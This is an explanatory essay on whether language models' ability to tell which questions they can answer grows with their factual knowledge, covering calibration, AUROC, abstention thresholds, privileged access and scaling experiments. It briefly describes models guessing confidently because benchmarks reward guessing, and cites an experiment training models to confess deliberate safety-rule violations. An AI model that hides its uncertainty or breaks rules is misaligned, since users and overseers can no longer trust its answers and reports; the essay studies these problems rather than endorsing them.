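# Does a language model's self-knowledge improve as its factual knowledge grows?

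## What it means for a model to know what it knows, and how this is measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, including answers to factual questions. Newer and larger models answer more of these questions correctly, but none answers all of them. A model's self-knowledge is its ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. Users depend on this ability to know which answers to check, and a model with a search engine needs it to decide when to search.

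Researchers disagree about whether self-knowledge improves as factual knowledge grows. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported that larger models are better at judging their own answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that most progress on simple factual questions came from models holding more facts, not from better awareness of the limits of their knowledge.

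"Knowing what one knows" covers several things. Suppose two models are asked a question that Yona and colleagues use as an example of an obscure fact: on which US television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first air? Neither has learned the answer. One names a station, and the other replies that it does not know. The second model behaved better on this question, but that does not establish that it knows itself better, because a model that declined every question would have given the same reply. The first model may have assigned its guess a very low probability and output it anyway because its training rewarded guessing.

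OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Judged by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, the two models know about the same amount, but o4-mini made almost three times as many errors. The newer model may have better self-knowledge, or it may only be more willing to decline.

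Answering this means keeping four properties apart:

- Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.
- Discrimination is how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.
- The answer threshold is the level of confidence below which the model declines to answer.
- Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same data lacks.

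Researchers often call all of this metacognition, a term from psychology for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no consensus on what the word means for language models. Two papers that both report better metacognition may therefore have measured different things.

### Where confidence can be read

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text, which doesn't label statements as true or false. A large model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday that way. If it never learned the date, it can still produce a plausible one. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, give answers that people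 rate highly and solve reasoning problems. This can change how confident the model sounds and how often it declines to answer, even when it teaches the model no new facts.

Researchers have several ways of getting a confidence figure out of the result, and the figures need not agree.

The most direct source for measuring a model's confidence is its token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the letter "B" can be used as its confidence in option B. Confidence in free-form answers is harder to measure because the model's probability is spread over all the wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

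Kadavath and colleagues used two measures that avoid this difficulty. For P(True), they had the model propose an answer, showed it that answer and recorded the probability it gave to "true". For P(IK), or "probability that I know", they added a small output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. The training target is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, so if six samples in ten are correct, the ideal P(IK) is 0.6.

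Verbalised confidence is simpler still, since the researcher just asks the model how confident it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The method works on any chatbot, including those whose token probabilities the developer keeps private, but the scores are sensitive to the prompt's wording. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked for confidence in the same answers using differently worded but equivalent prompts. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With a cut-off at 80% confidence, between 4% and 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer flipped.

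Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement is good evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, but agreement is weaker evidence that it does, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

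The last signal is whether the model abstains, or declines to answer. Users see this signal most often, but it carries the least information because it is a single yes or no that depends on both the model's confidence and its threshold for answering.

### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of calibration. Among all answers to which a model assigns confidence *p*, a fraction *p* should be right, so that of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 are correct. Real models produce too few answers at any exact level to check this directly. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each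 bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *n* is the total number of answers and *M* is the number of bins. Bin *m* contains *n*ₘ answers, with accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ. An ECE of zero means that accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

The usual score for discrimination is the AUROC, an abbreviation of "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Pick one of the model's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random; the AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

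$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what confidence assigned at random would achieve.

Suppose a model answers six questions. Its three right answers have confidences of 95%, 80% and 60%, and its three wrong answers have confidences of 70%, 50% and 30%. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. The exception is the right answer at 60% paired with the wrong answer at 70%. The model's calibration is much worse. Its average confidence is 64%, but only 50% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident by 14 points.

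The ECE of the same six answers depends on the choice of bins. It is 14 points with two bins split at 50%, but 22.5 points with three bins of two answers each. The model was underconfident about its two surest answers and overconfident about the next two, and these errors partly cancelled out when the answers shared a bin. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

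Subtracting 14 points from every confidence in the example lowers the average to 50%, in line with accuracy, but leaves the AUROC at exactly 0.89, since the order of the answers has not changed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that a model that inflates all its confidences equally keeps its AUROC. An engineer can often repair poor calibration by adjusting the model's outputs. Guo and colleagues found that dividing a network's raw outputs by one well-chosen number was surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. But a correction that preserves the order of the answers cannot repair poor discrimination.

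A model can have perfect calibration or perfect discrimination without the other. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But every pair of right and wrong answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to trust. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the opposite case, a respondent who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This respondent discriminates perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled.

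Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that most AUROC values lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Meyer and colleagues tested two models from different families on 100 trivia questions and obtained higher values, 0.96 and 0.94, for verbalised confidence, but only 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further samples. Agreement did worse partly because the models repeated some mistakes. For four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. With so few errors, however, all four AUROC values could change considerably on a different set of questions.

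### The answer threshold, coverage and risk

A model's confidence affects what a user sees only once the model or its developer sets a threshold below which the model declines to answer. The best threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The best threshold is therefore 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3 points. With no penalty it is zero, and a model should always guess. Most benchmarks impose no penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

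Two quantities describe a model that sometimes declines to answer: coverage, the share of questions it answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) plot risk against coverage as the threshold moves, to show the model's performance at every setting. In the six-answer example, a model that answers everything has coverage of 100% and risk of 50%. A threshold of 55% leaves four answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 67% and risk is 25%. A threshold of 75% leaves only the two surest answers, so coverage is 33% and risk is zero, but the model has withheld one right answer. The AUROC is 0.89 at all of these thresholds.

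For this reason, two models' error rates can be compared fairly only at equal coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two ways of computing confidence for the same image-recognition network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with one method and more than 20% with the other. Since the network and the coverage were the same, the difference must come from discrimination.

OpenAI's two models do not meet this condition. As given earlier, GPT-5-thinking-mini had coverage of 48% and risk of 54%, and o4-mini had coverage of 99% and risk of 76%. Kalai and colleagues tested both models again in 2026, listing the newer one as GPT-5-mini. They asked the SimpleQA questions once without further instructions and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

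| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |

When both models answer nearly every question, their error rates are almost the same, so most of the original gap came from their different thresholds for answering. Still, GPT-5-mini's refusals were far from random. Without the instruction to guess, it gave about three quarters as many right answers as it did with it, but only about a quarter as many wrong ones. Random refusals would have reduced both in the same proportion, so its confidence does distinguish, to some degree, between questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong. We can learn almost nothing about o4-mini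 from these figures, because it declined so rarely. A fair test would be to raise o4-mini's threshold until it also declined 63% of the questions, then compare the two models' remaining errors.

At any given coverage, a model that knows more will make fewer errors, even if it declines questions at random, so lower risk at equal coverage does not by itself show better discrimination. AUROC has a similar problem. Servajean and Servajean warn that ability at the task affects how much information is available for confidence judgments.

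Discrimination also determines how many right answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To lower its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still has to withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only when the AUROC is about 0.95 or higher.

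### Privileged access

Calibration, discrimination and risk all compare confidence with the correctness of the answers, regardless of where the confidence comes from. A model might give a low figure for the question about *To Serve and Protect* because something in its own processing indicates that the fact is missing, or because old television trivia is hard for models in general, which an outsider could guess from the question alone. In a footnote about P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues worry that the model may have learned how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself. Either source of confidence can produce a high AUROC, but only the first involves privileged access.

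Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use a thermometer to show that an accurate self-report need not come from introspection. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the reading. The person can then correctly report whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who saw the reading. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation.

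Researchers test whether a model has privileged access to itself by comparing what it can tell about itself with what another model can tell about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a prompt would be an even number, and trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, it presumably draws on something that is not in the record. Binder and colleagues found this advantage on simple tasks. Song and colleagues asked models to judge how much randomness had gone into generating a sentence, and found that they did no better on their own sentences than on those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed.

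Privileged access would not guarantee correct answers either. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could report its internal uncertainty faithfully, saying "I am confident" only when it would give the same answer again, and still be confidently wrong about the world.

### The question in four parts

These properties do not necessarily improve together. In the image-recognition networks that Guo and colleagues studied, adding layers or widening them reduced errors but worsened calibration. A developer can reduce a model's wrong answers by raising the confidence required before it answers, without changing how well that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is closest to self-knowledge in the plain sense of telling known from unknown, but many studies report only calibration or the number of refusals.

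Self-knowledge could therefore improve in four ways as a model's accuracy rises, and we need to specify which one we mean. The model's confidence could match its success rate more closely, or it could separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. The model's threshold for answering could move to a level that better fits how serious an error would be. The model could also gain information about its own knowledge that an outside observer could not have worked out.

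## Theory: should self-knowledge be expected to grow with knowledge?

There are theoretical reasons to expect a model's self-knowledge to improve as its factual knowledge grows, and reasons to expect that it won't. A model that knows more facts has more to check an answer against, which should help it separate right answers from wrong ones. But it also stops making its most obvious errors, and those that remain may be harder to recognise. Which effect is larger depends on which facts the model learns as it grows.

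### Reasons to expect growth

Each new fact a model learns can expose errors in its answers to other questions. Suppose a model gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened. If it has also learned that the bridge's engineer was born in 1925, that fact is evidence against the date. A smaller model that never learned the engineer's birth year lacks this evidence, and may be as confident in 1931 as in a date it learned properly.

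How much cross-checking helps depends on how closely facts are connected. Kalai and colleagues analyse an extreme case, which they call arbitrary facts, where the right answer to each question is random and independent of the answers to all the others. Birthdays come close to this, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model check another person's. If self-knowledge grows through cross-checking, we should expect it to grow more for the dates of public events than for birthdays.

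Another argument for growth is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this by turning a language model into a judge. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more probability than it would get from an even spread over all the false alternatives. A birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the bar is 1 in 364. The judge then takes a test in which half the statements are true and half are false ones picked at random. For a model trained on error-free text, the result is:

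$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own outputs that are false, and err_judge is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses to a question. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between how often statements above the bar occur in the training text and how often the model outputs them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, while a gap remains, rescaling the probabilities of those statements would improve the model's predictions.

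The factor of two arises because each false date counts for less in the test than in the model's output. The false dates share half of the test, so each makes up 1/728 of it, but the judge accepts a false date only if the model outputs it with a probability above 1/364, which is at least twice as much. The judge can also reject a true date if the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model outputs such low-probability dates as often as the training text contains them, but it spreads them over so many candidates that nearly all are false.

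The inequality also limits how often a model can misjudge statements. A calibrated model that gets 60% of birthdays wrong can misjudge at most about 30% of the test statements, and one that gets 20% wrong can misjudge at most about 10%. Random guessing would misjudge 50%. A calibrated model that produces few false statements must therefore also be fairly good at telling true statements from false ones.

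This is weaker support for growing self-knowledge than it may seem. The inequality does not establish that judging improves faster than producing, since its upper limit on judging errors falls only in proportion to the errors the model produces. More importantly, the test uses random false statements, while self-knowledge concerns the false statements that the model itself proposes, which are the ones it considers most probable. If the model's best guess at a birthday is wrong, it will almost always still give that guess a probability above the threshold of 1 in 364, and the judge will accept it. So a model could become very good at rejecting random wrong dates while remaining poor at rejecting its own wrong guesses.

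### Knowing a little can be harder than knowing nothing

On OpenAI's page about the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that small models can also avoid hallucinating, and that a small model can sometimes find its limits more easily than a large one. If a user asks a question in Māori, a model that knows no Māori can reply that it doesn't know, but a model that knows some has to work out how confident it should be.

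The model that knows no Māori doesn't need to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't, because "I don't know" is the right response to all of them. Its AUROC on Māori questions is undefined, since it has no right answers to compare with its wrong ones. Self-knowledge becomes difficult when the model knows only part of a subject. It should become easier again once the model knows nearly everything it is likely to be asked. On this view, learning can make self-knowledge harder in one subject and easier in another at the same time.

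According to the same page, being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. That is a good reason to expect that small models can be calibrated, but it is not evidence that they discriminate well.

### More facts, but no clearer boundary

Yona and colleagues attribute most progress on simple factual questions to models storing more facts, while models' awareness of what they know lagged behind. More data, larger models and better training recipes can often add facts. Yona and colleagues conjecture that awareness may be harder to improve because models may lack the information needed to fully separate their correct answers from their errors.

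Their main evidence is that AUROC values in the literature range from 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one study they cite, a method that samples several answers and compares their meanings averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In another, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. In a third, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, which require many obscure facts.

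These figures show that discrimination is limited, but they are weak evidence that it has stopped improving. They come from different models, methods and questions, and Yona and colleagues do not arrange them by date or by the models' factual knowledge. If AUROC had risen steadily from 0.70 to 0.85 as factual knowledge grew, the same range would appear in a review of this kind. Comparing successive model generations on the same questions is a more direct test.

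Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a limited ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They generated 25,000 answers and drew the confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one skewed high for right answers and one skewed low for wrong answers. They then corrected the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that only the overlap would force the model to withhold valid answers. To cut its errors from 25% to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its valid answers.

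Both error rates in the simulation are shares of all questions, including those the model declines. After withholding 52% of its correct answers, the model answers 36% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declines 59%. About one in eight of the answers it gives is therefore wrong. Yona and colleagues chose the amount of overlap to resemble published results, so the simulation cannot show whether the overlap shrinks as models learn.

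Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models were trained to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules. The training worked for violations but did not carry over to hallucinations. They infer that a model can't report an error it does not represent internally. That is one explanation, but the training might have failed to transfer for other reasons.

Yona and colleagues answer three objections, two of which concern what developers should work on. One is that work on uncertainty will take resources away from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that the two efforts complement each other, and that basic accuracy can still improve a lot in fields such as image understanding. The other is that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a model can flag a single doubtful date or line of code without hedging everything else. Neither objection affects whether discrimination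 grows with knowledge.

The remaining objection comes from researchers who think that models already contain a usable representation of truth, which better probes (small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity) will extract. If so, low AUROC values reflect crude methods of reading confidence, and models may know their limits better than published results suggest. Yona and colleagues reply that this assumes a single representation of truth that works for the whole range of rare facts. They doubt that one exists, because current probes generalise poorly, but they accept that searching for it may ease the trade-off. They also report evidence that reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer, express their confidence better than other models even though they hallucinate more. This suggests that error rates and awareness of errors can change independently.

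### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model may be able to tell which questions it is likely to get wrong and still answer them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to scoring that doesn't penalise wrong answers, so that even a 1 in 365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They imagine two models with similar knowledge. Model A signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates, while Model B always guesses when unsure. Model B ranks higher on every benchmark that counts only right answers, even though Model A is more trustworthy.

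Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and which models to release, so benchmarks that reward guessing affect the models. In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested how rewarding guesses could discourage a useful fix. They gave four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. With the fix, each model answered every question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The wrong-answer percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

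| Model | Right, normal | Wrong, normal | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones from every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues also stated the scoring rule in the question and used the second answer to improve the guess wherever guessing carried no penalty. With these changes, the version with the check scored higher for all four models at every penalty they tried.

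The table also provides evidence about discrimination. Gemini 3 Pro knew far more of the answers than GPT-5, but the check removed about one in seven right answers and about two thirds of wrong answers from each model. That corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.77 for each, so the more knowledgeable model was no better at separating its wrong answers from its right ones by this method. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models come from different companies and Kalai and colleagues did not design the test to compare them.

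The argument about scoring explains where a model's threshold for answering ends up. If developers reward accuracy, a model can gain knowledge and keep guessing, so its users will see no improvement in its caution. This fits the SimpleQA results for OpenAI's two models, where most of the gap between them disappeared once both had to guess.

### Where new knowledge lands

Some gaps will remain however well a model learns. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated model will produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate at least close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses a method devised by Alan Turing, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be new from the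 share of observations in a large sample that occur only once. If many facts appear only once, the training data probably missed many others. The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, and a model that later learns to decline to answer can escape it.

How often a fact appears also affects which gaps close first. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked the results with an automated system. They modelled the quality of the references as

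$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The number of works stands in for how often the topic appears in training data, which developers rarely disclose. In 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β, so a model ten times larger gains about as much as it would from a topic with 1,600 times more literature.

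Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and noise. A network stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with one another. Frequent repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference, so it can recall facts with weaker signals. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Smith and colleagues call this "coverage expansion, not uniform improvement". Even the largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, a topic with 32 works, compared with 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million.

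A similar pattern appears in short questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on facts from seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 percentage points of accuracy. The gain was 7 points on the easiest level, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the most obscure. Some of this pattern is built in, because Li sorted the questions partly by which reference models could answer them, but it fits the idea that the boundary of a model's knowledge moves outwards through rarer facts as the model grows. Newer models were not detectably better than older ones of the same size.

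At the edge of its knowledge, a model often knows part of an answer. In May 2024, Li asked GPT-4o about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. The model knew the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Similarly, a model may know a place or institution but not the year it opened or was founded. For the best-known places and institutions in Li's test, models recalled names 73% of the time and founding or opening years 47% of the time. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened. Models answered 37% to 47% of questions about years incorrectly, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals.

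Half-knowledge also makes up a larger share of the failures as models grow. In the study by Smith and colleagues, 28% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell between fully verified and entirely unverified, and 42% were entirely unverified. The middle group contains real papers with a wrong detail, along with cases the checker could not settle. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the shares were 15% and 13%. The middle group therefore shrank overall but rose from 40% to 54% of the references not fully verified. The study did not measure confidence, so we can't tell whether the models could recognise these errors.

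### A worked example: blanks and near-misses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. Of its 60 errors, 40 are blanks, where it knows nothing relevant and guesses, and 20 are near-misses, where it knows the subject but gets the detail wrong. Its confidence is either high or low. It is high on 90% of right answers, 10% of blanks and 70% of near-misses. That makes 36 confident right answers and 18 confident errors, 4 from blanks and 14 from near-misses.

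A right answer has high confidence with probability 0.9, and a wrong one has low confidence with probability 42/60, or 0.7. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer therefore has higher confidence 63% of the time and the same confidence another 34%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80.

The model then learns more facts and gets 80 questions right. It still has 5 blanks and 15 near-misses, and its confidence follows the same rules as before. About 11 of its 20 errors (55%) now have high confidence, up from 30% of errors before. The AUROC falls to 0.675.

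The opposite happens if learning removes the confident errors. Suppose the model again reaches 80 right answers, but by correcting all 20 near-misses and 20 of the blanks. Only 20 blanks remain, with 2 confident errors among them, and the AUROC rises to 0.90.

| | Right | Blanks | Near-misses | Confident errors | Confident answers that are wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 40 | 40 | 20 | 18 | 33% | 0.80 |
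| Mostly blanks removed | 80 | 5 | 15 | 11 | 13% | 0.675 |
| All near-misses removed | 80 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 3% | 0.90 |

The last two rows have the same accuracy and the same rules for setting the model's confidence. The AUROC differs only because the mix of remaining errors differs. Under these rules, AUROC equals 0.90 − 0.30*m*, where *m* is the share of errors that are near-misses. It falls whenever learning raises that share, even if the number of near-misses goes down.

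Users are better off in both cases. Before learning, a user who trusted only the confident answers would have been wrong a third of the time. When learning removes mostly blanks, this error rate falls to 13%, even though AUROC drops. The model's self-knowledge would therefore appear to get worse in a study that reports only AUROC and to improve in one that counts only confident errors.

The pattern in Smith and colleagues' references, where partial errors made up a growing share of failures, resembles the case in which mostly blanks disappear. Blanks may also turn into near-misses as a model learns, for example if it learns that Hackergame exists before it learns the names of the challenges. The example holds fixed how the model assigns confidence, which real learning may change. Newly learned facts might carry less confidence than familiar ones, which would lower the AUROC further. Cross-checking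 against other facts might lower confidence in near-misses, which would raise the AUROC. To keep the AUROC at 0.80 after losing most of its blanks, the model would have to be confident about only 37% of its near-misses, down from 70%. A model can therefore improve greatly on the hardest errors while its accuracy rises and its AUROC stays flat.

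## Experiments on model families that differ in size

Learning more facts can raise or lower discrimination, depending on which errors disappear, so the effect has to be measured. The best-controlled comparisons use families of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes. Larger models in a family have more factual knowledge, and if they also have better self-knowledge, size is the likely cause. Models from different companies also differ in data and post-training, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate. Model names usually give the size in parameters, with M for million and B for billion.

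### Anthropic's models from 2022

Experiments of this kind began with Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who tested four models with 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters. The models shared the same design, and each was pretrained on 850 billion tokens. The researchers used models with no training beyond pretraining, except in a quick check on a model trained with human feedback, which looked badly calibrated until they rescaled its probabilities.

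The first experiments used multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. On BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, these probabilities matched success rates more closely in larger models, and more closely still when the prompt included five solved examples. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full.

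Larger models were also more accurate, but their accuracy may not explain their better calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues compared the individual BIG Bench tasks, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration. A model could do badly on a task and still be well calibrated on it, or the reverse.

A list of options also makes the problem easier, because the model can pick the best option without knowing whether any of them is true. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the 52B model chose it too rarely, and adding 20 solved examples to the prompt did not help.

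The models did better when they judged one option at a time. Kadavath and colleagues paired each question with either the correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong one and asked the models whether that answer was correct. The 52B model was well calibrated, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. But people had written the wrong options, and a model's own wrong answers should be harder for it to reject.

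Kadavath and colleagues tested this harder case by having models judge answers they had proposed themselves and measuring P(True), the probability a model gives to "true". The tasks were trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems, short programming tasks and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

With a general prompt containing six solved examples, the 52B model gave noticeably higher P(True) to its right answers than to its wrong ones, but the values were unreliable. Most lay near 50%, and nearly all its arithmetic answers scored above 50%, whether right or wrong. Showing it 20 solved examples from the task itself mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC, which measures how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones.

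Showing the model several of its own answers before it judged one also improved self-evaluation, considerably on tasks with short answers but less on programming and maths problems with long ones. In one prompt, the model sees the question of who was the third president of the United States and five of its earlier answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. It then has to judge whether "James Monroe" is correct. The spread of answers is a sign of uncertainty, and Jefferson's two appearances suggest a better candidate.

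Kadavath and colleagues also compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on answers whose P(True) exceeded 50%. The gap grew with model size, and they concluded that the ability to judge answers improves faster than the ability to produce them. The gap is an imperfect measure of this, because it can grow as accuracy rises even if the model gets no better at judging its answers. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever the model's accuracy. If 10% of all answers are right, 23% of the answers it keeps are right, a gain of 13 points. If 40% of all answers are right, 64% of the answers it keeps are right, a gain of 24 points.

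An experiment in the appendix gives better evidence. Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers written by models of every size, and computed the AUROC for each pairing. Larger models were better judges, but answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging. Growth therefore had two opposing effects, as the theory would suggest. It made models better at judging answers, but it also made their errors harder to spot. Between 800M and 52B parameters the first effect was larger, since AUROC still rose with size when models judged their own answers.

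### Predicting success before answering

To obtain P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues trained each model to predict its own success from the question alone. They used questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and sampled 30 answers to each. The training adjusted the whole model as well as the small output that gives P(IK).

They trained one version on trivia only and another on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and writing Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives results for the 52B model, including the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model whose confidence is always 50% scores 0.25. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score gets worse when calibration gets worse.

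| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia ranked the questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it was poorly calibrated, with a Brier score not far from that of a constant 50%. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score to about a fifth of its value and raised the AUROC by only 0.06. On LAMBADA, both discrimination and calibration suffered. The trivia-trained model gave low P(IK) to nearly every question and did worse than a constant 50%. The GSM8K Brier scores are misleadingly good because the model failed most of those problems and could score well by always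 predicting failure.

The largest models also had lower calibration error on trivia than the smallest, and the AUROC of trivia-trained models on the three other tasks generally rose with size. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks often stayed poor, mostly because the models were underconfident.

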